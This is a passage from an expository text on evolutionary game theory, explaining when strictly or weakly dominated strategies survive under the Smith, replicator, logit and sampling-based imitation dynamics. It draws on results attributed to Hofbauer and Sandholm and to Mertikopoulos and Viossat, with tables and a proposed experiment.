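The second step lowers the twin's payoff by a small amount $d$ against every opponent, so scissors strictly dominates it. Under the replicator dynamics, the twin dies out because nothing restores it. Under the Smith dynamic, some users of the twin now switch to scissors, but users of rock and paper also switch to the twin during each cycle. If $d$ is small, the cycle moves only slightly, and the twin keeps a substantial share.

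Hofbauer and Sandholm compared how large $d$ can be under the Smith dynamic and under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, in which agents switch to strategies that earn more than the population average. In their comparison, a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −2. The table gives the largest disadvantage $d$ at which the twin's share still reaches a given level in each cycle.

| Share the twin reaches | Smith dynamic | Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic |
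|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| **5%** | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| **1%** | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The twin does better under the Smith dynamic because users of a currently losing strategy will switch to any strategy with a higher payoff, even if that payoff is below average.

The outcome in rock-paper-scissors depends on the exact formula for the dynamics, so Hofbauer and Sandholm built a different game for the general theorem, on the triangle of possible shares for three strategies. Inside a small circle around the only equilibrium, common strategies earn more, which pushes the population outwards. It is pushed back outside a larger circle, where rare strategies earn more. Between the circles the direction of the payoffs turns gradually, without creating another equilibrium, so the population has to keep circling there under any dynamic that meets the four conditions. It passes through states where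 the third strategy is a best reply, and innovation prevents that strategy's twin from disappearing.

The payoffs in this "hypnodisk" game are not averages over random pairwise meetings, so it is a less familiar kind of game. But Hofbauer and Sandholm note that payoffs like these are common in applications such as road traffic, where delays rise nonlinearly with congestion. The numerical results above come from an ordinary matching game.

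A small departure from imitation can overturn the standard result. In another simulation, the dominated twin survived when agents followed a dynamic that gave 90 percent weight to the replicator dynamics and 10 percent to the Smith dynamic. The twin can also survive when agents choose approximate best replies. Under the logit rule, it repeatedly reaches nearly two-sevenths of the population when both the noise and the twin's disadvantage are close to zero.

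The Smith dynamic doesn't eliminate weakly dominated strategies either. In the minigame, refusers switch to accepting at a rate equal to the share of low offers, and nobody switches back. If, at the start, 90 percent of offers are high and 30 percent of responders accept low ones, about 63 percent of responders would still refuse a low offer in the limit. Refusers survive because their disadvantage vanishes as the population converges, whereas the twin in rock-paper-scissors has a permanent disadvantage and survives only because the population never settles.

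### When being rare or common is an advantage

Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) argued in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics* that the important difference between learning rules is whether they favor rare or common strategies, rather than the division between imitation and innovation that Hofbauer and Sandholm's results seem to suggest. A smooth rule that introduces unused strategies necessarily favors rare ones, because even a small inflow of players is large relative to a tiny share of the population. Many plausible forms of imitation also favor rare strategies, and others favor common ones.

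In the usual model, an agent meets one random person and so considers each strategy in proportion to its share of the population. Mertikopoulos and Viossat let the agent meet several people. An agent who lists the different strategies in the group and picks one considers rare strategies more often than their shares would imply. An agent who considers the majority's strategy favors common strategies, as does an agent who keeps their current strategy whenever someone else in the group uses it.

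Their simplest example involves an agent who looks for someone with a different strategy and tries again after meeting someone with the same one. Suppose that strategy 1 always earns $u_1$, strategy 2 always earns the smaller amount $u_2$, and the agent makes at most two attempts. A user of strategy 1 finds a user of strategy 2 with probability $x_2(1+x_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two shares. If agents then copy a strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff, the flows in the two directions balance when

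$$x_1x_2(1+x_1)\,u_2=x_1x_2(1+x_2)\,u_1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_2=\frac{2r-1}{1+r},\quad r=\frac{u_2}{u_1}.$$

Strategy 2 survives if it earns more than half as much as strategy 1. At two-thirds of strategy 1's payoff it keeps 20 percent of the population, and at 90 percent it keeps about 42 percent. It survives because users of the more common strategy more often need a second attempt to find someone different, and that attempt gives them another chance to switch. With up to $m$ attempts, strategy 2 survives if it earns more than $u_1/m$.

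This example has two weaknesses. Agents decide whether to copy a strategy without comparing it with their own, so they constantly move from the better strategy to the worse one. The result also depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding 10 to payoffs of 10 and 9 raises the dominated strategy's share from 42 to 46 percent, although the difference between the payoffs is still 1. The replicator dynamics don't depend on the zero point.

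Mertikopoulos and Viossat's main theorem therefore covers agents who do compare payoffs. When there are only two strategies, the one that earns more then grows at the other's expense, so a dominated strategy again needs a cycling population to survive. Mertikopoulos and Viossat considered continuous imitation rules that favor rare strategies and satisfy a form of positive correlation. For any such rule and any level below one half, they constructed a hypnodisk game in which the dominated strategy's share eventually stays above that level. If the rule favors common strategies instead, the level can be anything below one, but only if the dominated strategy starts out common enough.

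They also gave an example in which the cycle comes from outside, because the opponents alternate between L and R. Strategy 1 earns 1 against L and 0 against R, strategy 2 earns 0 against L and 1 against R, and strategy 3 always earns slightly less than strategy 2. Agents make up to four attempts to find someone with a different strategy, and switch to it only if its current payoff is higher. In the simulation, strategy 3 keeps an average share of around 20 percent when it earns 0.05 less than strategy 2, and around 10 percent when it earns 0.1 less.

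### Which rules describe people?

The rules differ in how much people must know to use them. The next table summarizes their effects from interior starting points. Here, "strictly dominated" means strictly dominated by another pure strategy.

| Rule | What an agent must know | Strictly dominated strategies | Weakly dominated strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replicator dynamics, through imitation** | Own payoff and one other person's | Die out | May survive |
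| **Second-order replicator dynamics, from rest** | Total past payoff of every strategy | Die out | Die out |
| **Exact best replies** | Current payoff of every strategy, without error | Die out | Die out |
| **Copying a better result** | One result of one's own and one of someone else's | Die out | May survive |
| **Trying each strategy once** | One result for every strategy | May survive | May survive |
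| **Smith dynamic** | Current payoff of own strategy and of one alternative | May survive | May survive |

The two rules in the table that eliminate weakly dominated strategies make unusual assumptions about agents. One requires agents to be perfectly sensitive to small advantages, and the other requires them to remember early advantages without ever discounting them. Both are possible, since people who can calculate may see that accepting is never worse than refusing, and an institution may keep complete records of past results. But the experiments on mechanisms that Cabrales and Ponti cited are some evidence against sharp best replies.

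The case that strictly dominated strategies survive is also incomplete. Sampling and imitation from a few encounters are plausible, and researchers on the evolution of cooperation had already studied conformist imitation, but this doesn't show how often people use these rules or how strongly the rules favor rare strategies. Contributions to public goods are consistent with Sethi's model, but also with altruism. Lahkar and Mahanta's sampling model only partly fits the results of the ultimatum experiments.

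Hofbauer and Sandholm also accept that people will avoid a strategy once they know another strictly dominates it. Their results apply where people can't easily make that comparison, as in large games with many participants and changing payoffs. A small payoff table in a laboratory makes strict dominance easy to see, so a dominated twin would be unlikely to survive there.

A more informative experiment would give subjects two strategies that always earn the same, without telling them so, in a game where the other payoffs keep changing. If the ratio of the two strategies' shares stays constant, apart from chance, the standard models are a good approximation. If the shares become equal, people favor rare strategies or sample strategies without regard to popularity. If the more common of the two gains further, people favor common strategies. The speed of the change would indicate how large a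 disadvantage a dominated strategy could overcome in the same setting.
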